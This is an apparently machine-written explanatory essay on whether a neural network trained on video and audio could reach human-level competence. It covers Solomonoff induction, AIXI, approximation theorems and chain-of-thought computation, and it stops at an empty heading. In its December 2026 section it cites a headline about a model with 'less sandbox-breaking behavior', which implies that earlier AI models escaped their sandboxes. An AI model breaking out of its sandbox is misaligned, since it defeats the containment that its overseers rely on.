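# Could a general learner trained on video and audio reach human-level competence, and what stands in the way?

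## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

A general learner is a computer system that uses one learning procedure for many kinds of task, rather than a separate design for each. Large neural networks, the programs behind current AI, are the closest thing to one built so far. Some of the people who build them have long believed that such a system could reach human-level competence, meaning it could do what a typical adult can, and that science already has the necessary theory. The usual comparison is with young children, who learn a great deal before they can read, mostly by looking and listening. Perhaps a machine with enough video and sound to learn from could do the same.

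Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A large enough neural network can represent what a competent human's brain computes. That is, some setting of its internal numbers makes it compute the same thing.
2. With enough data and training, a learning procedure will find that setting.
3. Video and audio carry enough information for the purpose, since children learn largely from sight and sound.
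4. The necessary computing power exists, or money can buy it.

If all four hold, nothing fundamental is missing. Engineers still have to settle the training method, gather the data and pay the bill.

Premise 2 is easy to accept if "enough data" can mean any finite amount, but premises 3 and 4 then hold only if that amount is available, and it could be more than the world contains. The phrase "a learning procedure" is also vague. If it leaves the training method open, premise 2 means only that some procedure would succeed, which is a much weaker claim than that the procedures engineers use now would succeed.

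### A network that predicts the next frame

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. It multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple step to each sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The results are the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Large models have many billions of parameters.

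A simple example is a video with a single row of four pixels, in which a bright dot moves one pixel to the right every frame. If the current frame is (0, 1, 0, 0), the next is (0, 0, 1, 0). A minimal network for predicting the next frame has one layer, no extra step, and 16 parameters, one for each pairing of a current pixel with a predicted pixel. If every parameter starts at 0.25, the network predicts a uniform grey, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is the sum of the squared errors: 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

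Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. It uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, the slope is −1.5 for the parameter that links the lit pixel to the correct next position, and +0.5 for the three that link it to wrong positions. The slope is zero for the other twelve because their input pixels are dark. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter for the correct position rises to 0.40 and the three for wrong positions fall to 0.20. The prediction becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) and the loss drops to 0.48. After many such steps, on frames with the dot in different places, the network predicts the movement correctly.

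The next frame of the video served as the right answer, so nobody had to label the data. Researchers call it self-supervised prediction when a model learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data. In supervised learning, a person instead labels each example with the answer, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat.

Real systems first cut their input into tokens, which may be pieces of words, patches of video or slices of sound. A language model predicts the next token of a text much as the toy network predicts a frame. Compute is the amount of arithmetic involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The toy network uses 28 FLOP to make one prediction. A large training run uses so many that researchers often count in PF-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

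### Who has held the argument

The best-known early version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI. In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post from January 2015, he wrote that solving a hard problem requires a model that is powerful enough to represent a solution and that people can train in practice. He argued that large, deep neural networks meet both requirements.

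Sutskever's main reason for thinking neural networks powerful enough starts from the speed of human perception. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, but people can recognise a face or an object in about 0.1 seconds, enough time for each neuron to fire only about ten times. So the brain must recognise an image in about ten sequential steps, with a huge number of neurons working in parallel at each step. A layer of an artificial network also performs one step of parallel computation. Sutskever concluded that a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds, if its connections have the right values. The network doesn't have to be astronomically large, because the brain isn't.

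Sutskever called the claim a plausible hypothesis, not established science. Real neurons might be much less powerful than artificial ones, but they might also be much more powerful, in which case ten layers would be too few. The argument also covers only fast tasks, such as recognising a face. It sets no upper limit on the network needed for a task like planning a house move, which takes a brain vastly more than ten steps. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, Sutskever and Jeff Dean, also of Google, both told audiences that big ten-layer networks could equal humans at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds, given enough training data. Both also admitted that the excitement rested on empirical results. In a December 2024 talk, transcribed as *Pre training Is Dead*, Sutskever recalled the ten-layer claim and judged that much of his work from that time was correct,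 "but some not so much".

Sutskever's belief that large neural networks can be trained rested on experience and very little theory. Lecture slides by Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), *Success is the only possible outcome*, credit him with the strongest wording, that with a large enough network, labelled training set and budget for processors, "success is guaranteed". In a 2015 interview with David Beyer, he used the slightly weaker phrase "almost necessarily". But in a podcast that year, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he explained that gradient descent on such networks comes with "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" and that it works in practice anyway. The guarantee in the slides therefore expresses a practitioner's confidence rather than a mathematical result.

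Sutskever relied on one theorem, a 1984 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Suppose a learner chooses among a finite number of functions, M. Once the number of training examples exceeds log M by a small constant factor, every function's error on the training examples will be close to its error on new ones. A network with N parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32N) forms, so a small multiple of 32N examples is enough. This guarantee covers only the gap between the two errors, and it assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can reduce the training error, and Sutskever's own experiments include a failure. He trained networks on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones. They learned it for strings of 25 and 29 bits, but never for 31. His explanation was that training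 begins with easy correlations and works up to harder ones, and parity offers no easy ones. He added that this doesn't make parity unlearnable, but it does show how premise 1 can hold for a task while premise 2 fails in practice.

The word "labelled" in the slides matters even more here, because ordinary video has no labels. In 2015 Sutskever called unsupervised learning, which means learning structure from unlabelled data, "completely mysterious", and he told Beyer that he couldn't even say what one should want from it. His example was a computer that passively watches a lot of YouTube and then learns to recognise objects better than it otherwise could, which he said nobody had yet achieved. The most confident early statement of the argument therefore left out learning from unlabelled data, the case that premise 3 is about. Self-supervised prediction has since become the standard way to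 train large models, above all on text, so the argument is worth reconsidering for video and sound.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has given a popular reason to favour video. In a February 2026 speech, covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he estimated all public internet text at about 10^14 bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, or what people upload to YouTube in half an hour. He concluded that training on text alone cannot reach human level. Even if he is right about text, premise 3 requires video and audio to be sufficient, and a count of bytes can't establish that, especially since most of the bytes in a video repeat what was in the previous frame.

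A broader version of the argument comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain and regards the brain as a universal learning machine. Cannell has said that people have basically known how to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) for at least a decade, because AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, already lays out the main components: a predictive model of the world, a planner and a critic that judges outcomes. He considers GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to have been mostly a predictive model with a bit of the critic and no planner yet. But a list of components is far from a method for training them, so it hardly changes the case for premise 2.

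### Possible, feasible, likely

People who say that a machine "could" learn from video to match a human may mean one of three things. They may mean that it is possible in principle, given unlimited time, memory and data. They may mean that it is feasible with the recordings, chips and money that now exist. Or they may be predicting that developers are likely to build human-level AI this way rather than another way.

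The gap between the first two can be enormous. Sutskever gives a good example, the nearest-neighbour method, which answers a new question by looking up the most similar one in its memory. In principle it can solve any problem by storing the correct answer to every conceivable input, but no memory in the physical universe could hold them all. A proof that a learner succeeds "with enough data" may show no more than this, in which case it wouldn't help anyone with limited resources.

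Feasibility alone also isn't enough to predict what will be built. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not through models built exactly like today's. Someone could likewise think that a learner trained only on video and audio is possible, even affordable, and still expect no company to build one, because text is cheap and plentiful and has worked so well. The argument's conclusion, that only method, data and cost remain as obstacles, is most interesting as a claim about feasibility. Much of the support for premises 1 and 2 concerns what is possible in principle.

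### Human-level at what?

"Human-level" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to four kinds of competence. *Perception* is recognising what is in a scene or a sound. *Language* is understanding and producing speech or writing. *Physical skill* is acting on the world with a body, from walking to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Expert work* is work that takes long training, such as drafting contracts or proving theorems, and the sensible comparison there is with an adult trained for the job rather than a typical adult. A system can be far ahead of people in one kind and far behind in another, so a claim of human-level competence means little unless it specifies the kind.

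Definitions of AGI differ over whether they require physical abilities. Under a widely used scheme by Morris and colleagues, physical interaction makes a system more general but isn't required, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A system that can't handle physical objects could therefore qualify under that scheme, but it would fail the test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a random kitchen.

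There is also a dispute over whether humans are general. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states the everyday view that human intelligence is general because it lets people cook, read, argue and do mathematics. LeCun thinks this generality is an illusion. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and gave as evidence that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory and speed to search many lines of play. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains, like large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so can in theory learn anything computable "given enough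 time and memory (and data)". He also pointed out that humans invented chess.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that even if they are, finite memory, time and attention confine people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Much of the disagreement arises because Hassabis is making a claim about what is possible in principle, while the reply concerns what a real brain can do with the resources it has. The two positions can both be true. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that humans vary so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. Naming the kind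 of competence and comparing with a typical adult solves some of that problem, though hardly all of it.

A machine that matched typical adults at all four kinds of competence would be remarkable whether or not people called it, or the adults, general. But the dispute over that word affects premise 3. If evolution has specialised people for the physical world, as Goldfeder and colleagues hold, a child may start with a good deal that it doesn't get from what it sees and hears. A machine given the same sights and sounds would start without it, and might need other data or a better design to make up the difference.

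### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest public systems now do expert work that few people could do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them a calculation that physicists had abandoned as too laborious. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that a thousand copies of the model, working together, turned an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, and that more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports record scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on tests of multistep professional work and scientific work at a computer. Physical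 skill is further behind but improving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relates from Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 has controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that it beat most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. As recently as February, LeCun said that no robot can do what a cat can do.

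These systems learned largely from text and code, and then from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and training rewards the actions that score well. Anthropic lists the training material of Fable 5.1, the previous version, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and data generated by other models, and according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the section on training data for version 5.2 has no meaningful differences. The success of these systems is therefore good evidence that a general learner can reach expert level at many kinds of work when it starts from what people have written down. It doesn't settle premise 3, because a model that has read physics textbooks did not have to work out physics from watching things fall. Google's models come closer to learning from video and audio alone, but they also use text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini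 3 Pro Model Card* lists audio and video in the training data, alongside text, code and images. Even Gemini Omni Flash, which is built to make and edit video, learned partly from text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* notes that its training videos and recordings came with written captions.

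## What an ideal predictor is guaranteed to learn

Premise 2, that enough data and training will lead a learning procedure to the right answer, has a mathematical ideal behind it. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence by weighing every explanation that a computer program could express. No computer can carry out this method, called Solomonoff induction, but its guarantee is much broader than that of the Valiant theorem Sutskever relied on. It limits the errors of the predictions themselves, and it holds for any source that a program can describe. A video file is a sequence of bits, so the guarantee covers video and sound as much as text.

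### A weighted pool of explanations

The learner sees a sequence one bit at a time, and before each bit it gives a probability for 0 and for 1. An explanation is any rule that supplies such probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, starts with a pool of explanations, each with a positive weight, where the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the explanations give it:

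P_mix(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

Suppose the pool holds three explanations: every bit is 1 (weight ¼), the bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 (weight ¼), or each bit is a fair coin flip (weight ½). The sequence begins 1, 1, 1. That opening has probability 1 under "all ones", 0 under alternation and ⅛ under the coin, so the mixture's probability for it is the weighted sum, 0.25 + 0 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. Bayes' rule sets each explanation's new weight to its share of that total. "All ones" rises to 0.8, the coin falls to 0.2 and alternation falls to 0. The mixture now predicts another 1 with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

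Solomonoff put every computable explanation into the pool, meaning every rule that a program can compute. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Each starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A 10-bit explanation starts at about one in a thousand and a 40-bit one at about one in a trillion.

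The same weights result from running random coin flips as a program on a universal computer, one that can run any program. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. Because short programs are more likely to come up, the method favours simple explanations, but it keeps complicated ones until the data rule them out.

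### Why the mixture catches up with the best explanation

The usual score for such predictions is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. The loss is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5, and 3.3 bits for 0.1. The losses over a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

The guarantee follows in two lines. No term in the mixture's sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms: P_mix(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

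loss of the mixture ≤ loss of explanation i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

In the toy example, "all ones" has no loss on an endless run of ones and a weight of ¼, so the mixture's total loss on that run never exceeds 2 bits (it is 1.68 bits after three ones). When each computable explanation has a weight near 2^(−K), the mixture's total loss exceeds that explanation's by at most about K bits, however long the sequence is.

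If the pattern involves no chance, the bound also limits the number of wrong predictions. Whenever the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen only about K times. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an endless film generated by a program whose shortest version is N bits long. Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N errors on the film and then predicts the rest perfectly. For sources that do involve chance, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared differences between predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, come to at most K × 0.69, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

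People understandably take this for a guarantee of general learning, because nobody has to label data or design the learner for a task, and the source may change over time as long as some program describes how. If the physical world is computable, a claim Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate, the guarantee covers both falling cups and conversations.

Two reservations apply even to a learner with unlimited computing power. First, K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that amount can be large. Sterkenburg points out that for any given sequence, one can choose a language that makes the difference as large as one likes. Second, the bound doesn't determine when the errors will occur. A predictor could do well on a year of video and then lose many of its K bits in the first minute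 of an unfamiliar situation.

### No computable predictor is reliable everywhere

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. The argument applies equally to any learning machine. In Sterkenburg's version, we start with any predictor that a computer can run and build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits so far and choose a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, and that program predicts it perfectly. But the original predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step and never improves.

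For example, a simple predictor might always give a probability of 0.9 that the last bit will repeat. The recipe then produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, a pattern a child would soon notice. A better predictor that also checks for alternation would predict this sequence well, but the recipe would produce a different sequence that it predicts badly.

So no computable predictor can be reliable for every computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture is reliable for all of them only because it isn't computable. Leonid Levin later brought the theory closer to being computable by including programs that may get stuck. A computer can then approach the mixture's probability for a whole sequence from below by calculating for longer and longer. But the prediction for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and its estimates can move up or down, so nobody can tell how close they are. The calculation also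 has to stop at some point to give a prediction. Sterkenburg notes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again.

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and that every learner that can actually run needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Premise 2 could still be true, because the sequence that defeats a predictor is constructed from that predictor's inner workings, and ordinary video doesn't arise that way. If brains are approximately computers, as Hassabis holds, people would also fail on sequences constructed against them, so a machine could match a typical adult without being universal. But since no proof can show that one runnable learner succeeds at everything, premise 2 requires the learner's bias to suit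 the world.

### No free lunch, and the reply from real data

A theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 appears to show that no bias is better than any other. Suppose there are ten objects, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of eight. The other two can be labelled in four ways, and if all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses will be half right on average. Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. People have often cited this "no free lunch" theorem as a reason to design a separate learner for each kind of problem, which would rule out a general learner.

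Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that an average over all labellings is almost entirely an average over noise. Fewer than one in a million bit strings of any given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for random labels, in which no model of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing on a large enough dataset, because there is nothing to learn. They also used trained networks to compress the real labels of several tabular datasets and two standard image datasets. For most of these datasets, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the original labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

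They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even in kinds of data they weren't designed for. In one experiment, they turned rows of tables, such as records of flight delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, but the networks still did well on new rows, and a bound based on the simplicity of their solutions accounted for nearly all of their success. In another, they gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured repetitive sequences.

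There is similar evidence from images and sound. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text. It compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG image format, and speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the model itself, which is far bigger than the data. Text-trained models with 3.2 million parameters or fewer made both kinds of file larger. So some of what a large model learns from one kind of data carries over to others.

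Wolpert's theorem is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the general learner, but the claim that a learner prefers simplicity is vague. Sterkenburg observes that every predictor favours sequences that are short in some code, so the claim means little until someone specifies the code. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any decent predictor exploits statistical regularities, so good compression is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but doesn't demonstrate it. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many short programs that run for a long time. This means a pattern can be very simple in Kolmogorov's sense and still require more computation than the network can do.

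### Networks trained on random programs

One direct way to push a network towards Solomonoff induction is to train it on the outputs of random programs. When training sequences come from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, which updates the weight on each source as it reads a sequence. A network that learned perfectly from the programs' outputs would therefore behave like Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of limited length and running time. Its parameters would stay fixed after training, and it would adapt to each new sequence using the part it had already read.

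Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions that can in principle express any computation. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 steps of 128). Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's score, so they used a looser benchmark, a loss calculated from the program that produced each sequence, with redundant instructions removed. All the networks had a lower loss than this benchmark, although they saw only the programs' output and never the programs themselves. Larger networks did better, and errors rose with the length of the program.

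For simpler sources, in which the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the ideal Bayesian prediction, so trained networks can be compared with the ideal exactly. The networks tested were transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. After training on such sources, the largest of each matched the algorithm on sequences of 256 bits. Gradient descent can therefore reach the ideal prediction, at least when the set of possible explanations is small enough.

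The results were weaker on data less like the training data. When networks trained on random programs were tested on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, the transformers showed only a small gain in accuracy. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers failed badly and LSTMs declined gradually, whereas the exact algorithm works at any length. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers failed because of how they encoded position, since the training data included no positions beyond 256. A different encoding might well have helped. But the failure shows that a network can match the ideal predictor on familiar data without having its guarantee on other data.

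Random programs are also a poor source of interesting data. One could draw a cow or print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues made some instruction sequences more likely than others, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that the mixture stays universal after such reweighting as long as every program keeps a nonzero probability. They regard human-made text as better suited to human tasks. Video of everyday life might have the same advantage for physical tasks, though no finite collection covers every program.

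### A tiny average error can hide a huge one

Training never reaches the exact minimum. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out what happens when a predictor falls slightly short of it. They write η for the predictor's extra expected log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture. They measure its error in each environment (their word for a source in the pool) as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities.

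The weighted average of the extra error across environments is at most 0.69η. In a single environment of weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w, and Li and Teng proved that no better general bound exists.

Suppose an environment has K = 40 and a predictor has η = 0.001. The environment's weight is about 2^(−40), or one in 1.1 trillion. The predictor's average extra error is below 0.0007, too small to notice. In this one environment, though, the ideal predictor's total error would be about 40, while the penalty term for the imperfect predictor is 0.001 × 2^40, or about 1.1 billion, both up to constant factors.

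Suppose the environment always produces one fixed sequence, and the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability q of about 2^(−40). A modified predictor matches the ideal one except that, after this opening, it replaces the next N predictions along the sequence with 50/50 predictions. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the fraction q of cases that begin this way, so the expected added loss under the mixture is at most qN bits. For 1.1 billion replacements, that is about 0.001 bits. But in this environment the opening always occurs, and each replacement adds ½ to the squared error.

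A training run would be very unlikely to reveal the problem. If sequences appear in proportion to the weights, this environment comes up about once in a trillion sequences, and Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on 64 million.

This result is a worst case, since Li and Teng proved that such bad predictors exist but not that gradient descent produces them. Their condition is also stricter than it looks, because a predictor with a finite η over endless sequences has a finite total error in every computable environment. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can achieve this when the pool is universal. For real networks, the result therefore applies only to sequences of limited length, which also limits the damage such predictors can do. But a billion bits is not much video, since an hour at 5 million bits per second takes 18 billion.

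Developers can remedy this by devoting a share λ of the training data to an important family of environments. The extra error averaged over that family is then at most of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. With λ at 1% and η still 0.001, this bound is about 7, however rare the family was before. So premise 2 depends on which situations the data contain as well as on how much data there is. A low average loss on a huge collection of street video is weak evidence about what the model will predict when a child runs out between parked cars, unless the collection has enough scenes like that.

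### AIXI, a definition of ideal behaviour

Solomonoff induction only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind, added actions and rewards to it and named the result AIXI, the model that Cannell credits with laying out the main components of AGI. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The pool now contains every computable environment, again with more weight on the simpler ones, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations and rewards come in. AIXI then considers every possible policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions in response to what happens. It works out the total reward each policy would earn in each environment, averages these totals by weight, and follows the policy with the highest average:

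AIXI = the policy π that maximises w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + w₃V₃(π) + …

Here Vᵢ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment i. Exploration needs no separate rule, because pulling an unknown lever is worthwhile if the information could bring enough reward later.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can do better in particular environments. The definition also requires a rule for comparing rewards now with rewards later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a case in which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step, so no optimal policy exists.

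The starting weights also matter more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data correct a poor starting point, but an agent's actions affect what it sees, so it may never see the data that would correct one. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) object that AIXI treats the agent as separate from the world, whereas real agents are part of it and other agents form beliefs about them. They propose a version in which the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else.

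None of this gives engineers a practical method. AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff's mixture, and it also requires a search over all policies. Computable approximations exist, and some provably improve with more computing power, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues say that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. They think the theory lends some support to the current approach of training a large predictor and adding planning on top, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

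*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives a formula for how long a universal search takes. If the shortest solution takes ℓ bits to describe and T steps to run, the search needs about 2^ℓ × T steps to find it. That is about a trillion times the solution's running time at 40 bits, and about 10^90 times at 300 bits. The paper also describes how learning can shorten the search. If certain pieces of code recur in past solutions, the learner can give them short names. New solutions that use those pieces then take fewer bits to describe, and each bit saved halves the search time.

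## What real networks can represent and what training can find

Universal search tries programs one after another, whereas training a neural network improves a single set of parameters by gradient descent. Premise 1 therefore requires that some network of practical size can give the right answers with suitable parameters. Premise 2 requires that gradient descent finds those parameters, or ones nearly as good.

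### The universal approximation theorem

Supporters of premise 1 often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989 for networks whose simple step is an S-shaped curve, and Kurt Hornik extended it to many other steps in 1991. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. If that layer has k units, the network computes

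g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + c₂σ(a₂·x + b₂) + … + cₖσ(aₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is the list of input numbers, σ is the simple step, and the a's, b's and c's are the parameters.

The theorem applies to any continuous function f, meaning one whose output never jumps when the input changes slightly, on a closed and bounded region, such as all images with pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1. For any tolerance ε above zero, there are some k and parameters for which g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. In later versions, σ can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

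The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region, so a network that is accurate for brightnesses up to 1 may be very wrong at 2. The theorem also puts no limit on k and involves no data or training.

A lookup table satisfies the same kind of theorem. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. We can divide the region into cells by splitting each input's range into ten equal parts, then store the correct output for the centre of each cell. Every point is within 0.05 of its cell's centre in each input, so the stored value is never wrong by more than 0.05. Smaller cells can make the error arbitrarily small. Polynomials and sums of waves can also approximate every continuous function, so the theorem is no special reason to choose neural networks.

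This kind of universality can require an impossibly large table, because each added input multiplies the number of cells by ten. A function of two inputs needs 10^2 = 100 cells, and the four-pixel frame of the toy video needs 10^4 = 10,000. A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 10^784 cells, while the observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms.

According to *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026), the number of parameters that standard methods need grows like ε^(−n/s), where ε is the error, n is the number of inputs and s measures how smooth the function is. For 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, that is 10^1000 parameters. Even with s = 2, the small image would need about 10^392. A better network design cannot avoid this for arbitrary smooth functions, because Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method needs roughly this many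 parameters in the worst case, as long as the parameters vary continuously with the target function. Networks of practical size can recognise digits only because the function that sorts images into digits is far from the worst case.

### How depth avoids the exponential cost

Poggio, who studies brains and machine learning at MIT, thinks the helpful property is composition. He calls a function compositional if it breaks down into small functions that feed into one another, each with only a few inputs.

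Suppose a function of the 784 pixels combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 783 two-input functions arranged in ten levels. If no function magnifies the errors it receives, an error of 0.01 at each level adds up to at most 0.1 at the top. A table that approximates one of these functions to within 0.01 needs at most 100² = 10,000 cells, so all 783 tables together need about 7.8 million cells instead of 10^784. The exponent in Poggio's formula now contains the number of inputs to each small function instead of the number of pixels.

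Depth matters because later layers can reuse what earlier ones have computed. Two units that replace negative sums with zero can produce a single tooth, an output that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Feeding that output into an identical layer gives two teeth, and every further layer doubles the number. Twenty such layers, with 40 units in all, produce a zigzag of 1,048,576 straight segments. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it would need over a million units to produce the same zigzag.

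These examples are artificial, but Poggio has a much broader result. He calls a function efficiently computable if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. He shows that every such function has a compositional form of polynomial size, so a deep network of polynomial size can represent it. This supports premise 1 much better than universal approximation does, but a network of polynomial size can still be impractically large. If the parameter count were the cube of the number of pixels, a million-pixel input would need 10^18 parameters, a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has.

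Poggio also points out that nobody knows whether everything a brain does can be computed efficiently. He considers language and reasoning good candidates, but thinks emotions, drives and the regulation of the body might not be. This is speculation, and a machine might match what an adult does without reproducing every process behind it. Still, a proof about efficient computation supports premise 1 only for abilities that can be computed efficiently.

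### Longer computations, one token at a time

A network of fixed size does a limited amount of computation for each output, which is why Sutskever's ten-layer argument covered only fast tasks. A language model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. Several groups have proved that transformers working this way can simulate any Turing machine.

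Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, give a construction that shows how. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of symbols. A fixed table tells it what to do for each combination of its current state and the symbol under the head: which state to enter, which symbol to write, and whether to move left, move right or stay. In the construction, each token records one such step. To produce the next token, the network

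- adds up all the earlier moves to find where the head is now;
- finds the most recent token that wrote on that square, and reads the symbol;
- looks up the current state and that symbol in the table.

A transformer's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, can do the adding and the finding. The table fits in the parameters.

The same parameters therefore work for a computation of any length. But a million steps produce a million tokens, and the network must be able to consult all of them and compute precisely enough to pick out the right one. If it can, premise 1 is well supported for efficiently computable tasks. However, the construction starts from a known table, which a learner would have to find.

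### Few examples, but too many programs

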